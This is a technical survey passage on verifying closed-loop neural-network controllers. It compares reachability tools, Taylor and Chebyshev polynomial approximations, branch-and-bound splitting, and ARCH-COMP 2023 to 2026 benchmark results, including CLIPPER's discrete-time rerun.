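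Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, added the one-evaluation error bound for ReLU and spread each layer's work over several processor threads. On one ReLU benchmark, this version took 1.8 s where POLAR had taken 7.1 s. They compared it with six other tools on 30 problems, where it proved 26 properties and disproved the other four. The larger problems separated the tools most clearly:

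| Problem | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2.8 s | 1,980 s | 3.7 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 46 s | unknown | 34 s | 37 s |
| Attitude control | 8.6 s | unknown | 1.9 s | 20 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 529 s | failed in the first step | unsound result | unknown |

"Unsound result" means that CORA's sets failed to contain simulated runs of the quadrotor, which a correct enclosure must contain. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for all the tools, so the times favour the tool they knew best.

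Their most instructive comparison is with a baseline that combines α,β-CROWN for the network with Flow\* for the plant. The baseline disproved two of the 30 properties and proved none. α,β-CROWN bounds the network tightly, but the baseline passed only the range of the action to the plant, and the range is the wrong column of the slope table to rely on.

Whether a tool computes ranges or approximates the state as a function of the initial state explains less than Wang and colleagues suggest. They class CORA as a range tool, but it still proved most of the same properties. Its polynomial zonotopes can preserve the link between state and action through shared factors, even though those factors need not be the initial state.

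### Changing only the polynomial

Comparisons between tools rarely show the effect of a single choice because the tools differ in so many ways. To isolate one choice, Xie and Alanwar ran the same analysis twice, changing only whether they replaced each one-variable function with a Taylor or a Chebyshev polynomial. Both runs used the same polynomial zonotopes, step sizes and simplification rules. For each type of polynomial, they computed several sound error bounds and used the smallest.

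Taylor polynomials fail on wide sets because the Taylor series may not converge across the whole set. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at the complex points x = iπ and x = −iπ. A Taylor series converges only inside a circle around its centre that contains no such singularity. For a series centred at zero, that circle has radius π, so adding terms makes the approximation worse when x is above π or below −π.

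Let d be the distance from the centre to the nearest singularity. Xie and Alanwar prove that for large N, a Taylor polynomial of degree N can guarantee an error below a tolerance tol only up to a half-width of about

d · tol^(1/N),

which stays below d at every degree. In practice the limit is much lower. For a sigmoid at degree 16 and a tolerance of one millionth, they measured 1.42, less than half of π.

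Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, because their convergence depends on an ellipse around the real interval, and the ellipse can be as thin as necessary to avoid the singularities. If these lie directly above and below the centre, each additional degree divides the error by about

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This exceeds 1 for every half-width w. A wider set needs a higher degree, roughly in proportion to w/d, but some degree always suffices.

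The range [−4, 4] extends beyond π, so it shows the difference clearly. These are the largest errors for the sigmoid:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid itself varies by less than 1 on this range, so the degree-8 Taylor polynomial is useless there. Bernstein polynomials become more accurate as the degree increases, but slowly.

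A steeper function has closer singularities. For a sigmoid σ(x/τ), which becomes steeper as τ shrinks, the distance from an expansion centre m to the nearest singularity is √(m² + π²τ²). This distance is smallest at m = 0, the middle of the transition, where a policy switches from one behaviour to another. For tanh, the distance at m = 0 is half as large. If a tanh neuron's input runs from −2 to 2, the Taylor series about 0 does not converge over the whole range.

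The choice of polynomial can determine whether a requirement is proved, as two closed loops show. One is an oscillator whose damping term is x2/(1 + x1²), and in the other a steep sigmoid adjusts the damping. Each loop has a requirement covering 100 steps, and simulations indicate that both requirements hold. With Taylor polynomials of degree four, the enclosures grew so large that the analysis could no longer certify the requirement at step 17 for the first loop and step 21 for the second. With Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree, it proved both requirements. However, Xie and Alanwar deliberately chose initial sets that were too wide for the Taylor scheme but narrow enough for the Chebyshev scheme. Both schemes succeeded on smaller sets.

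The ratio between the widest initial sets that the two schemes can certify gives a fairer picture of the size of the effect:

| System | Chebyshev relative to Taylor, degree 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 1.07 to 1.16 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1.11 to 1.22 |
| Oscillator with sigmoid damping | 1.09 to 1.16 |
| TORA with sigmoid or tanh policy | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| Cruise control with tanh policy | 1.05 |
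| Planetary orbit | 1.02 |
| Two polynomial plants | 1.000 |

With neural policies, the gain is between 5% and 67%. The largest gains come from TORA, a standard benchmark in which a rotating mass must damp a cart's oscillation, and they appear only when the initial set is made far wider than the published one. With the tanh policy, the Taylor analysis still finished at 108 times the published width, and the Chebyshev analysis at 181 times. At the published sizes, both schemes proved the published requirements for TORA and cruise control, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits.

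On polynomial plants the two versions tie exactly, as in the paired runs described earlier. The Chebyshev version gains nothing with a ReLU policy either, because the difficulty there is a corner at zero rather than a distant singularity. The measured ratio for a closed loop with a ReLU policy was 1.000, and on isolated ReLU layers the Chebyshev version was slightly worse. For sine, cosine and the exponential function, which have no singularities, the gain is in theory at most a factor of two.

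### When the set becomes the limit

For the same derivative bound, Chebyshev's error bound at degree four is one-sixteenth of Taylor's. But on the pendulum and the two oscillators, the sets certified with Taylor are at most 1.22 times as wide as those certified with Chebyshev. Xie and Alanwar traced most of the lost improvement to how the analysis stores its remainders.

They raised the degree to 8 and above on the loop with the sigmoid damping, and both schemes stopped improving at about the same initial width. Simulated states stayed within a width of 1 and eventually contracted to a point, so the loop itself was not spreading. But the enclosures exploded once the box holding the remainders was about 1 wide. The analysis re-encloses the remainders in an upright box at every step, which brings back the wrapping effect even though Xie and Alanwar chose the surrounding shape for its flexibility.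 A better polynomial reduces the new error added at each step but doesn't stop the box from enlarging the error already there.

They expected a steeper sigmoid to widen the gap between the schemes, since it brings the singularities closer. The gap didn't widen, because the width at which the box fails shrank almost as fast.

They also had to revise their first closed-loop results, which had shown gains of 1.33 to 1.38, because their Taylor error bounds on sigmoids were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors. With tighter bounds, the gains fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. A comparison of polynomials can thus easily become a comparison of how carefully the errors were bounded. In the nonlinear range, their final Taylor version certified pendulum sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as JuliaReach's Taylor-model solver did, although JuliaReach was proving the harder, continuous-time result.

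The gap between Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures also narrows when layers are stacked. On single random tanh layers, the Taylor enclosure was 3.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev one for inputs in [−2, 2] and 45.7 times as wide for inputs in [−6, 6]. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3.

Taylor-based tools can often handle the same initial sets as Chebyshev-based ones if users divide the sets into pieces. On the oscillator with rational damping, the Chebyshev analysis handled the initial set whole, while the Taylor analysis covered it in two pieces at about twice the running time. For the boxed remainders, Xie and Alanwar propose, as future work, storing the box in a coordinate frame that turns with the set, an older technique from the numerical solution of differential equations.

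## How are network and plant combined, and what does splitting buy?

A tool needs a set shape and an approximation scheme for the network, and it can use a different shape and scheme for the plant. The tool has to combine states with actions in every control period, and tools differ greatly in how much of the link between state and action they preserve when they do so.

Akinwande and colleagues sort closed-loop verifiers into two families. Propagative tools push a set through the network and then the plant in each period. They are monolithic if one kind of abstraction covers both parts, and compositional if each part has its own. Combinatorial tools encode the loop as constraints with yes-or-no choices, such as whether a neuron's input is positive, and use a solver to search through the choices.

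### One abstraction for both parts

Verisig turns the network into part of the plant. For a neuron with input z, the function y(t) = σ(t·z) obeys

y′ = z·y·(1 − y), with y(0) = 0.5,

and at t = 1 it equals σ(z), the neuron's output. A solver for differential equations can therefore evaluate a sigmoid network by running such equations for one unit of artificial time per layer. Network and plant become a single system, so there is no join at which to lose anything.

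The drawback is that each neuron adds a state variable, as *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* explains. A policy with three layers of 100 neurons therefore adds 300 variables to the plant's own. On a three-variable benchmark with a sigmoid policy of that size, Verisig took 196 s and CORA took 2 s.

Sherlock and ReachNN avoid the extra variables by fitting one polynomial to the whole network, which Sherlock does by regression on sampled inputs. But a single polynomial has to approximate every bend in the network's output across the whole set, and such fits are often imprecise, according to the polynomial-zonotope paper. That paper was co-written by the developers of CORA, a competing tool.

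POLAR and CORA approximate each neuron separately. POLAR carries Taylor models in the initial state through both parts. CORA carries polynomial zonotopes, and its join is easy to follow in the running example, x_next = x + 0.5·π(x) with π(x) = relu(−x) − relu(x). Let x = α, with α in [−1, 1]. With a quadratic approximation of each neuron, the action is −α + 0.25β, where the new factor β covers the error. CORA stacks the two expressions into the pair

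(α, −α + 0.25β),

and the α in both places is the same factor. The next state is 0.5α + 0.125β, which lies within ±0.625. If CORA treated the second α as a new factor, it would combine states in ±1 with actions in ±1.25 and get ±1.625.

This join itself adds no error, but CORA loses precision through approximation errors and order reduction. Akinwande and colleagues see a more general weakness in monolithic propagation, which restricts network analysis to methods designed for plants.

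### Separate analyses joined at each step

A compositional tool can use one specialised method for the network and another for the plant. What it loses depends on what the network analysis passes to the plant analysis.

NNV passes sets of actions, usually star sets. Undecided neurons split these sets into pieces, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly if NNV keeps them separate. *OVERT* describes a run on TORA, a cart with a rotating mass, in which NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by the eighth step and had not finished after 12 hours. NNV handled only continuous time, so OVERT's developers had added the discrete-time support used in this run. Merging the pieces into a box prevents this growth but discards the link between state and action.

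JuliaReach analyses the network with zonotopes and the plant with Taylor models, so it has to convert between them in every period. The conversion replaces terms such as α² with independent factors, which matters little when the set is hardly curved. The polynomial-zonotope paper collects times from the tools' own publications. For cruise control with a ReLU policy, JuliaReach took 1 s and CORA 2 s. For TORA, which has a sine in its equations, JuliaReach took 2,040 s and CORA 13 s.

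CROWN-Reach bounds the policy between two linear functions of the state. Sasaki and colleagues report that it combines these functions symbolically with the Taylor models of the plant. By contrast, the unsuccessful baseline in the POLAR-Express comparison used similar components but passed on only the range of the action. CROWN-Reach still loses the curvature of the policy, since everything between the two linear functions counts as error.

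immrax builds a larger system, called an embedding system, whose variables are the lower and upper limits of a box around the states. A loop with n state variables becomes a system with 2n, and one simulated run of that system traces an enclosure of all runs of the original loop. This takes very little computation, and linear bounds on the policy preserve part of the link between state and action while the limits move. Between steps, however, only the box remains. A second algorithm in immrax reduces this loss by carrying polytopes, using a linearisation of the system around a central run.

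### The whole loop as a mixed-integer program

OVERTVerify and its successor OvertPoly are the main combinatorial tools for nonlinear plants. They encode a ReLU y = relu(x), with x between l < 0 and u > 0, using a variable z that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

The encoding is exact because the second and fourth constraints force y = x when z = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when z = 0.

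The plant must be approximated first. OVERTVerify breaks its equations into functions of one variable and bounds each with line segments. It rewrites a product of positive numbers as x·y = exp(log x + log y), which needs only one-variable functions and sums, and shifts variables that may be negative to make them positive. OvertPoly, described in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, avoids this rewriting. It places a grid over the variables of a plant function, divides the cells into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and stores an upper and a lower bound at each grid point. Binary variables select the triangle that contains the current state. A compact version numbers the triangles in binary, so ten variables are enough for 1,000 triangles.

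To get the next reachable set, the solver minimises and maximises each state variable. The cruise control problem has six variables, so it needs 12 programs per step, or 600 over 50 steps. Each equation of that plant involves only two or three variables, and OvertPoly leaves irrelevant constraints out of each program. Without this pruning, the analysis took 186 s instead of 12 s.

Within a program, the only error comes from approximating the plant. The tool loses more precision afterwards, when it stores the results as a box. It can postpone this loss by chaining several copies of the constraints, one per step, and solving for the last state directly. OVERTVerify does this only occasionally. For a pendulum with a policy of two 50-neuron layers, boxing after every step took less than four minutes and failed to prove the requirement. Adding two queries that spanned ten steps and one that spanned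 five raised the time to just under 12 minutes, and the proof succeeded.

OVERTVerify can also verify a requirement without computing a final set. It adds the violation of the requirement as a constraint and tests whether any solution exists. This reduced the time from 99 s to 77 s on one pendulum problem, and from 232 s to 79 s on a TORA problem. One-step boxes are still necessary because they set the range over which the tool approximates the plant.

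The number of steps that fit into one program depends on the tool. On a rigid-body attitude control problem with six state variables, OVERTVerify took more than three hours with three steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours with 20. However, OvertPoly's sets were looser by several orders of magnitude at 20 steps.

OVERT's developers found that solving time depended far more on the network's binary variables than on the plant's. But a large network does not necessarily have many neurons that need a binary variable. OvertPoly took 562 s on TORA with the standard policy and 2 s with a retrained policy of the same size. For the standard policy, tighter bounds on the neurons' inputs reduced the number of neurons that needed a binary variable from 126 to 53.

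According to the FABRIC paper by Akinwande and colleagues, propagation methods typically handle more state variables, while combinatorial methods give tighter sets but take much more computation.

### What a single split can fix

A tool can divide the set and analyse each piece with a fast method, instead of using a more precise method on the whole set. In the running example, splitting the initial interval at zero shows the best case. On [0, 1], relu(x) is x and relu(−x) is 0, so the policy is exactly −x and the next state lies in [0, 0.5]. On [−1, 0], the next state lies in [−0.5, 0]. Together the two pieces give the exact answer, [−0.5, 0.5], whichever slopes the linear bounds would have used on the unsplit interval.

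The position of the split matters. If the tool splits at 0.5 instead, both neurons remain undecided on [−1, 0.5]. With slope 0.5, the lower limit of the next state is −0.75, the same as without a split.

The benefit of splitting also depends on how the tool combines the network with the plant. Suppose it splits at zero but passes only the range of the action to the plant. On [0, 1] it pairs every state with every action in [−1, 0], so the next state can be anywhere in [−0.5, 1]. Together the two pieces give ±1, twice the true range, even though the analysis of the network is now exact. With m equal pieces the result is ±(0.5 + 1/m), so reaching ±0.51 takes 100 pieces, whereas two were enough when the tool passed linear functions of the state.

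That difference grows with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of n variables produces 2^n pieces, which is 4 for two variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. Halving each range a second time gives 4^n, or almost 17 million for twelve variables.

### Splitting only where necessary

Branch-and-bound avoids dividing the whole set equally finely. Li and colleagues describe the version in α,β-CROWN for requirements of the form F(x) > 0, where F could be the distance between two cars minus the required distance:

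1. Search for a counterexample with gradient descent, and stop if there is one.
2. Compute a linear lower bound on F over the whole box. If its minimum is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, halve the box and compute a new bound on each half.
4. Discard every piece with a positive bound, halve the others, and repeat until no pieces remain or the time runs out.

A coarse bound is enough to settle the easy regions, which then need no further splitting, so the small pieces concentrate where the margin is narrow. If time runs out before every region is settled, the verdict is "unknown".

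The simplest rule for step 3 halves the longest edge of the box. This depends on the units. In the cruise control problem, the lead car's initial position ranges over 20 m and its velocity over 0.2 m/s, so the rule chooses the position. Measured in kilometres, the position would range over only 0.02 and the rule would choose a velocity. A better rule uses the linear bound a·x + b that the tool has just computed and picks the variable with the largest

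|a_i|·(u_i − l_i),

where l_i and u_i are the ends of its range. This score estimates how much the variable affects the bound, and changing units leaves it the same. Li and colleagues generally prefer it, though it doesn't always help.

A verifier can also split a neuron by treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, but each case covers an irregularly shaped part of the input box, and ordinary bound propagation works only with the whole box. β-CROWN, which supplies the β in α,β-CROWN, handles this constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Where the neuron's input z is at least zero, F ≥ F − β·z, so a lower bound on F − β·z over the entire box is also a lower bound on F in that case.

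In the running example, the next state F equals 0.5x when x ≥ 0. Minimising 0.5x over the original box [−1, 1] gives −0.5. With β = 0.5, the expression to minimise becomes 0.5x − 0.5x = 0, which gives the true minimum for x ≥ 0. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes, and any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

### CLIPPER

Branch-and-bound of this kind was developed for networks on their own. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, extends it to the closed loop. It borrows OvertPoly's grid bounds for the plant but replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bound propagation, so it can also analyse sigmoid and tanh policies. Its analysis over several steps works as follows:

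1. CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one computation graph. For each step t, the graph contains a copy of the policy, the plant functions, and a linear layer that adds them up to produce x(t+1). The inputs are the initial state and any disturbances.
2. A fast first pass computes a box for each time step. These boxes give the ranges over which CLIPPER has to approximate the neurons and the plant.
3. CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear plant function between two linear functions whose slopes it can adjust, and does the same for the neurons.
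4. A backward pass through the graph expresses the bound on a later state as a linear function of the initial state and the disturbances. Terms from different time steps can therefore cancel.
5. If the bound proves the requirement, CLIPPER discards the piece. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the piece and returns to the bounding step.

By default, CLIPPER computes a new box after every period and uses the longer backward pass only for sets on which the check fails. OVERTVerify makes the same compromise.

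CLIPPER introduces a new choice of splits: it can split a neuron or a state variable, and it can split the state at any time step, not just the first. For example, splitting a coordinate of x(15) creates one case for runs that pass below some value at step 15 and another for runs that pass above it. The plant and policy approximations that use this coordinate then cover a smaller range in each case. Such a split can also separate runs that began together but drifted apart because of disturbances.

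Each case needs its own boxes from step 15 onward, so CLIPPER restarts the first pass there. The plant bounds sit on a grid, and if the cut falls between two grid lines, CLIPPER extends the plant's range to the nearest line. The two cases may then overlap, which duplicates some work but doesn't affect soundness, because every run still belongs to at least one case.

To choose a split, CLIPPER calculates the gradient of the current bound with respect to each state and each neuron. It uses the size of the gradient to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, so it can compare state splits with neuron splits. It then picks the state or neuron with the highest estimate and splits its range near the middle.

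### What the ablations show

Akinwande and colleagues tested the interior splits by running CLIPPER with and without them until it had 96 pieces. The unicycle is a simple car model with four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The attitude problem is the six-variable one mentioned above.

| Problem | Splits allowed | Time | Volume of final set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
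| Unicycle | Initial state only | 86 s | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | Any time step | 108 s | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Initial state only | 2,272 s | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Any time step | 2,619 s | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Interior splits made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume, but volume exaggerates the effect in several dimensions. If the improvement were equal in all directions, each side of the larger boxes would be only 8% to 9% longer. The comparison also used the same number of pieces for both methods rather than the same running time. Splitting only the initial state was faster on both problems, and the time saved would have allowed some further pieces.

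Another test compared ways of approximating the plant. The unicycle's equations contain the products speed·cos(heading) and speed·sin(heading). CLIPPER encloses each product as a whole. The alternatives bound the cosine, the sine and the multiplication separately, and the backward pass combines them. At step 15, CLIPPER's set had about 3.3 times the volume of the alternatives' sets, but took 12 s to compute instead of 88 s. This loss of precision is reasonable for a method that repeats the calculation on many pieces, provided that the time saved allows enough splits to recover it. The test doesn't show whether it does, because it used no splitting.

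Neuron splits have not been shown to help in this setting. The branching score never selected one on the competition benchmarks. Most of the error came from the plant, and only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle policy were undecided in the first pass. On these problems, CLIPPER's advantage must come from its fast bounds and its state splits.

The emergency braking policy of Cai and colleagues is a better test for neuron splits, because its plant is linear and its network is large enough to process images. Their analysis had left 3,868 cells undecided at 20 Hz. Akinwande and colleagues resolved 1,116 of them, but 1,105 of those required no analysis of the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time even with the brakes off. Bounding the loop with CLIPPER resolved only the other 11, and the experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. The score selected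 no neuron splits here either, although Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 cells to need them.

### What parallel hardware changes

The pieces are independent and the tool performs the same operations on each, so the work suits graphics processors well. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously. Computing many loose bounds can therefore be faster than solving one precise mixed-integer program, because mixed-integer solvers make little use of such hardware.

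Only some parts of the calculation benefit. The box for one period must be ready before the next period can start, so the periods in a long horizon must be computed one after another. In CROWN-Reach, only the network analysis runs on the GPU, while the Taylor models run on CPU threads.

Even where the work is fully parallel, hardware only divides the running time by a constant. Suppose a processor handles 32,768 pieces in the time previously needed for one. Halving one variable's range doubles the number of pieces, so 32,768 pieces, or 2¹⁵, are enough for 15 halvings. With two state variables, the tool can halve each range seven times, which makes every edge 128 times shorter. With twelve, it can halve each range once and has three halvings left. Halving all twelve ranges three times would take about two million batches of 32,768 pieces, and doubling the hardware would allow one more halving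 of one variable's range.

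## What can current tools verify, and how comparable are their results?

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that includes the cruise control benchmark, provides the fullest record of what these tools achieve on shared problems. Sasaki and colleagues published the 2026 results on 3 July. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part, all running on the same server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The organisers and participants wrote the report together, and they say they want to show the range of existing solutions without ranking them.

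The networks in the 12 benchmarks are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, and the maximum is 12 inputs and 6 outputs, both in an airplane model. Some benchmarks have several policies or starting conditions, so CORA's results cover 23 instances. Eight of these come from one benchmark, the aircraft collision avoidance system VerticalCAS, so the total number of proofs is a poor measure of a tool.

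### The 2026 results

The table shows selected results for the three tools that analysed sample-and-hold control. A time alone means the tool verified the requirement and Sasaki and colleagues mention no splitting.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s, 12 pieces |
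| TORA, stay within bounds | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 66 s, 240 pieces |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 pieces |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust policy | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 pieces | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 412 s, recursive splitting | 135 s, 640 pieces | not verified |
| Double pendulum, less robust policy | 4 | unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
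| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown; 10 s for a far smaller initial set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result listed | unknown; 7 s for a smaller initial set |
| CartPole | 4 | 227 s for a smaller initial set | unknown | no result listed |

All three tools also found violations in the airplane benchmark and in the double pendulum with its other policy. immrax, which assumes that the policy acts continuously, verified cruise control in 0.12 s, two TORA goals in 0.04 s each, and the robust navigation policy in 33 s with 225 pieces. Ten of the 12 benchmarks have a proof or a violation from at least one tool, and only docking and CartPole remain open for their full initial sets.

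The tools have settled VerticalCAS only in a simplified form. Once a second, the system advises a pilot how fast to climb or descend. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools assume that the pilot always chooses either the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. For one of the four initial climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety under the middle option and find a violation under the worse one. JuliaReach analyses only the middle option, so its "verified" result for this case does not show that the system meets the stated requirement.

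The number of pieces depends on the tool as much as on the problem. For the single pendulum, JuliaReach needed 12 pieces, while NNV used 1,400 in the previous year's competition. On a modified version of that pendulum, *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) reports that 160 pieces were enough to keep NNV's error from diverging.

### Why the tools differ on the hard problems

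In the quadrotor benchmark, six of the twelve state variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the policy must bring the altitude into a narrow band and hold it there. CORA proved this for the whole initial set in 33 s. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, even though it split the set into pieces and analysed them in parallel. JuliaReach succeeded only with initial ranges of ±0.004, a hundredth of the original width. Covering the full set would take a trillion (100⁶) pieces of that size.

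Sasaki and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's failure to insufficient precision but do not explain why the other tools did better. The difference probably comes from how the tools handle the curvature of the sigmoid policy. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can represent this curvature. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds, which cannot, so it has to split the set into small pieces. JuliaReach limits its Taylor models to first order in the initial state on every benchmark with listed settings, so it also loses the curvature, and it did not split this set.

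CORA's success here calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that its reachable sets for a twelve-variable quadrotor did not contain all the simulated runs. CROWN-Reach also proved the same property in the competition, which is separate evidence that CORA's verdict is right.

The order is reversed for the double pendulum. Its equations contain products of sines, cosines and squared speeds, divided by a term that also depends on the angles. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both split the initial set. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 s, although it spent almost seven minutes on recursive splitting for the standard navigation policy. This result may therefore be due more to the chosen settings than to a limit of polynomial zonotopes.

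On the double pendulum, JuliaReach used fewer pieces than CROWN-Reach but took twelve times as long. Each piece took JuliaReach about 11 s, compared with 0.3 s on TORA. Part of this difference is probably due to the double pendulum's more complicated equations and to the error tolerance, which JuliaReach's developers set to 10⁻⁹ for the double pendulum and 0.03 for TORA.

The organisers attribute the difficulty of verifying docking to the nonlinear speed limit in the requirement. The margin is also very small from the start. In the worst corner of the initial set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396, against a limit of 0.403, so an enclosure that overstates the speed by 2% overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach proved the requirement after its developers halved the range of initial velocities, which leaves a much wider margin.

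In CartPole, a policy balances a pole on a cart. It acts every 0.02 s, so a 10 s run has 500 control steps, ten times as many as cruise control. During the last two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency makes the enclosures too loose, which fits the earlier evidence about frequent control. CORA succeeded after its developers reduced every initial range to 40% of its width, which in four dimensions leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

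GoTube, which took part in 2024, is the only tool to pass CartPole from the full initial set, but its result is not a proof. It is a statistical method and used a confidence level of 90%, so Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, warn against comparing it directly with the other tools.

### What has changed since earlier editions

The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware as the 2026 competition. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, December 2025) lists the same verdicts as in 2026 for all four tools that returned that year. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026.

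The main change was in JuliaReach's running times, after its developers reorganised the libraries for Taylor models. The time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and the time for the first TORA problem fell from 232 s to 66 s. Part of this gain reversed an earlier slowdown, because the double pendulum had taken 25 minutes in 2024. JuliaReach also became slower on some short problems, such as the robust navigation policy, which went from 5.2 s to 7.6 s. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is faster than another.

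*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) describes the first edition, which had three tools and five benchmarks. On average, each tool verified fewer than two benchmarks. The 2023 edition introduced shared hardware and had three tools and ten benchmarks, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) report in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*. The 2024 edition expanded the suite to 12 benchmarks.

### CLIPPER's rerun in discrete time

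Akinwande and colleagues tested their branch-and-bound tool CLIPPER on the 2025 suite after replacing each continuous plant with a discrete-time one. They report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances. Those instances come from nine of the competition's 12 benchmarks. The comparison omits VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and CartPole, which CLIPPER does not support.

"Solved" also covers two different results. For eight instances, the requirement holds in the discrete model, and solving means proving it. For the other four, sampled runs indicate that the requirement fails, and solving means computing reachable sets anyway. Such a set is useful for measuring speed and precision, but it does not verify anything about the policy. Separating the two gives these counts:

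| Tool | Solved | Requirements certified | Sets computed where the requirement fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 | 3 |

CLIPPER leads CORA by one proof, for attitude control, and one set, for the airplane. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify solved every instance they support. Most of the remaining instances have sigmoid or tanh policies, which the two tools' encodings exclude.

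CLIPPER was fastest on most of the instances it solved. It took 0.5 s on cruise control, compared with 12 s for OvertPoly. CORA was faster on the unicycle (13 s against CLIPPER's 79 s) and on both navigation policies. CORA also produced the smallest final set on six instances, while CLIPPER did so on two. Akinwande and colleagues think CLIPPER did so less often because it stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which are prone to wrapping error when a vehicle turns.

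CORA's failures on attitude control and the airplane have been attributed to an abstraction that requires too much computation as systems grow. The competition results make this doubtful as a general explanation. In continuous time, CORA verified attitude control in 5 s and the twelve-variable quadrotor in 33 s, but no tool solved the quadrotor in discrete time.

CROWN-Reach's results changed even more. Of the eight requirements counted as true in the rerun, it verified seven in the competition and one in the rerun. The rerun used a different plant model, a modified version of the tool's source code, and settings chosen for continuous time. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

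### When the model decides the verdict

Three versions of the closed loop appear in these comparisons. In the standard competition version, the plant moves continuously and the policy acts at fixed intervals. In immrax's version, the policy acts continuously too. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method before theirs could analyse that case. In CLIPPER's rerun, the plant moves in forward Euler steps,

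x(k+1) = x(k) + δ·f(x(k), u(k)),

where u(k) is the action at step k. During each period of length δ, the state therefore moves in a straight line at the speed it had at the beginning.

The policy and the initial set stay the same, but the verdict can change:

| Requirement | Continuous plant, sampled policy | Continuous plant and policy | Euler plant, sampled policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | holds | fails | fails |
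| TORA, reach the goal (two policies) | holds | holds | fails |
| Attitude control | holds | unclear | holds |

The pendulum starts at an angle of up to 1.175 and must be between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for the sampled policy. When the policy acts continuously, a simulated run from the upper corner of the initial set is still above 1 at 0.5 s. Both results can be correct because the sampled and continuous policies produce different systems. The sampled system is the relevant one for a digital controller.

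A short calculation explains the failure on TORA. The cart's position x1 and velocity x2 follow x1′ = x2 and x2′ = −x1 + 0.1·sin(x3). Without the small sine term, the point (x1, x2) would circle the origin at a constant distance. It starts about 0.88 from the origin, and the whole goal lies within 0.93 of the origin.

An Euler step of 0.5 s multiplies this distance by √1.25, or about 1.118, and the sine term can reduce it by at most 0.05. After one step, x1 is about −0.98, well outside the goal. After two steps, the distance is at least 0.97, and it grows with every later step. Therefore, no policy could reach the goal in this model. Ten Euler steps per control period would reduce the artificial growth over 5 s from a factor of 3.1 to 1.13, so the problem is the step length.

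The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. Akinwande and colleagues report that five tools certified the first TORA instance, which requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. They list it with an Euler step of 1 s. With that step, starting from the centre of the initial set, where x1 is 0.65, the first three steps take x1 to 0, −1.33 and −2.65, and the third value is outside the allowed range.

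The policy cannot prevent this, because its action needs more than three steps to affect the cart's position. Every other starting state in the set also leaves the permitted range at the third step. Either the tools used a different step from the listed one, or this requirement fails. Without this instance, CLIPPER's certified requirements drop to five and CORA's to four, and the order of the tools stays the same.

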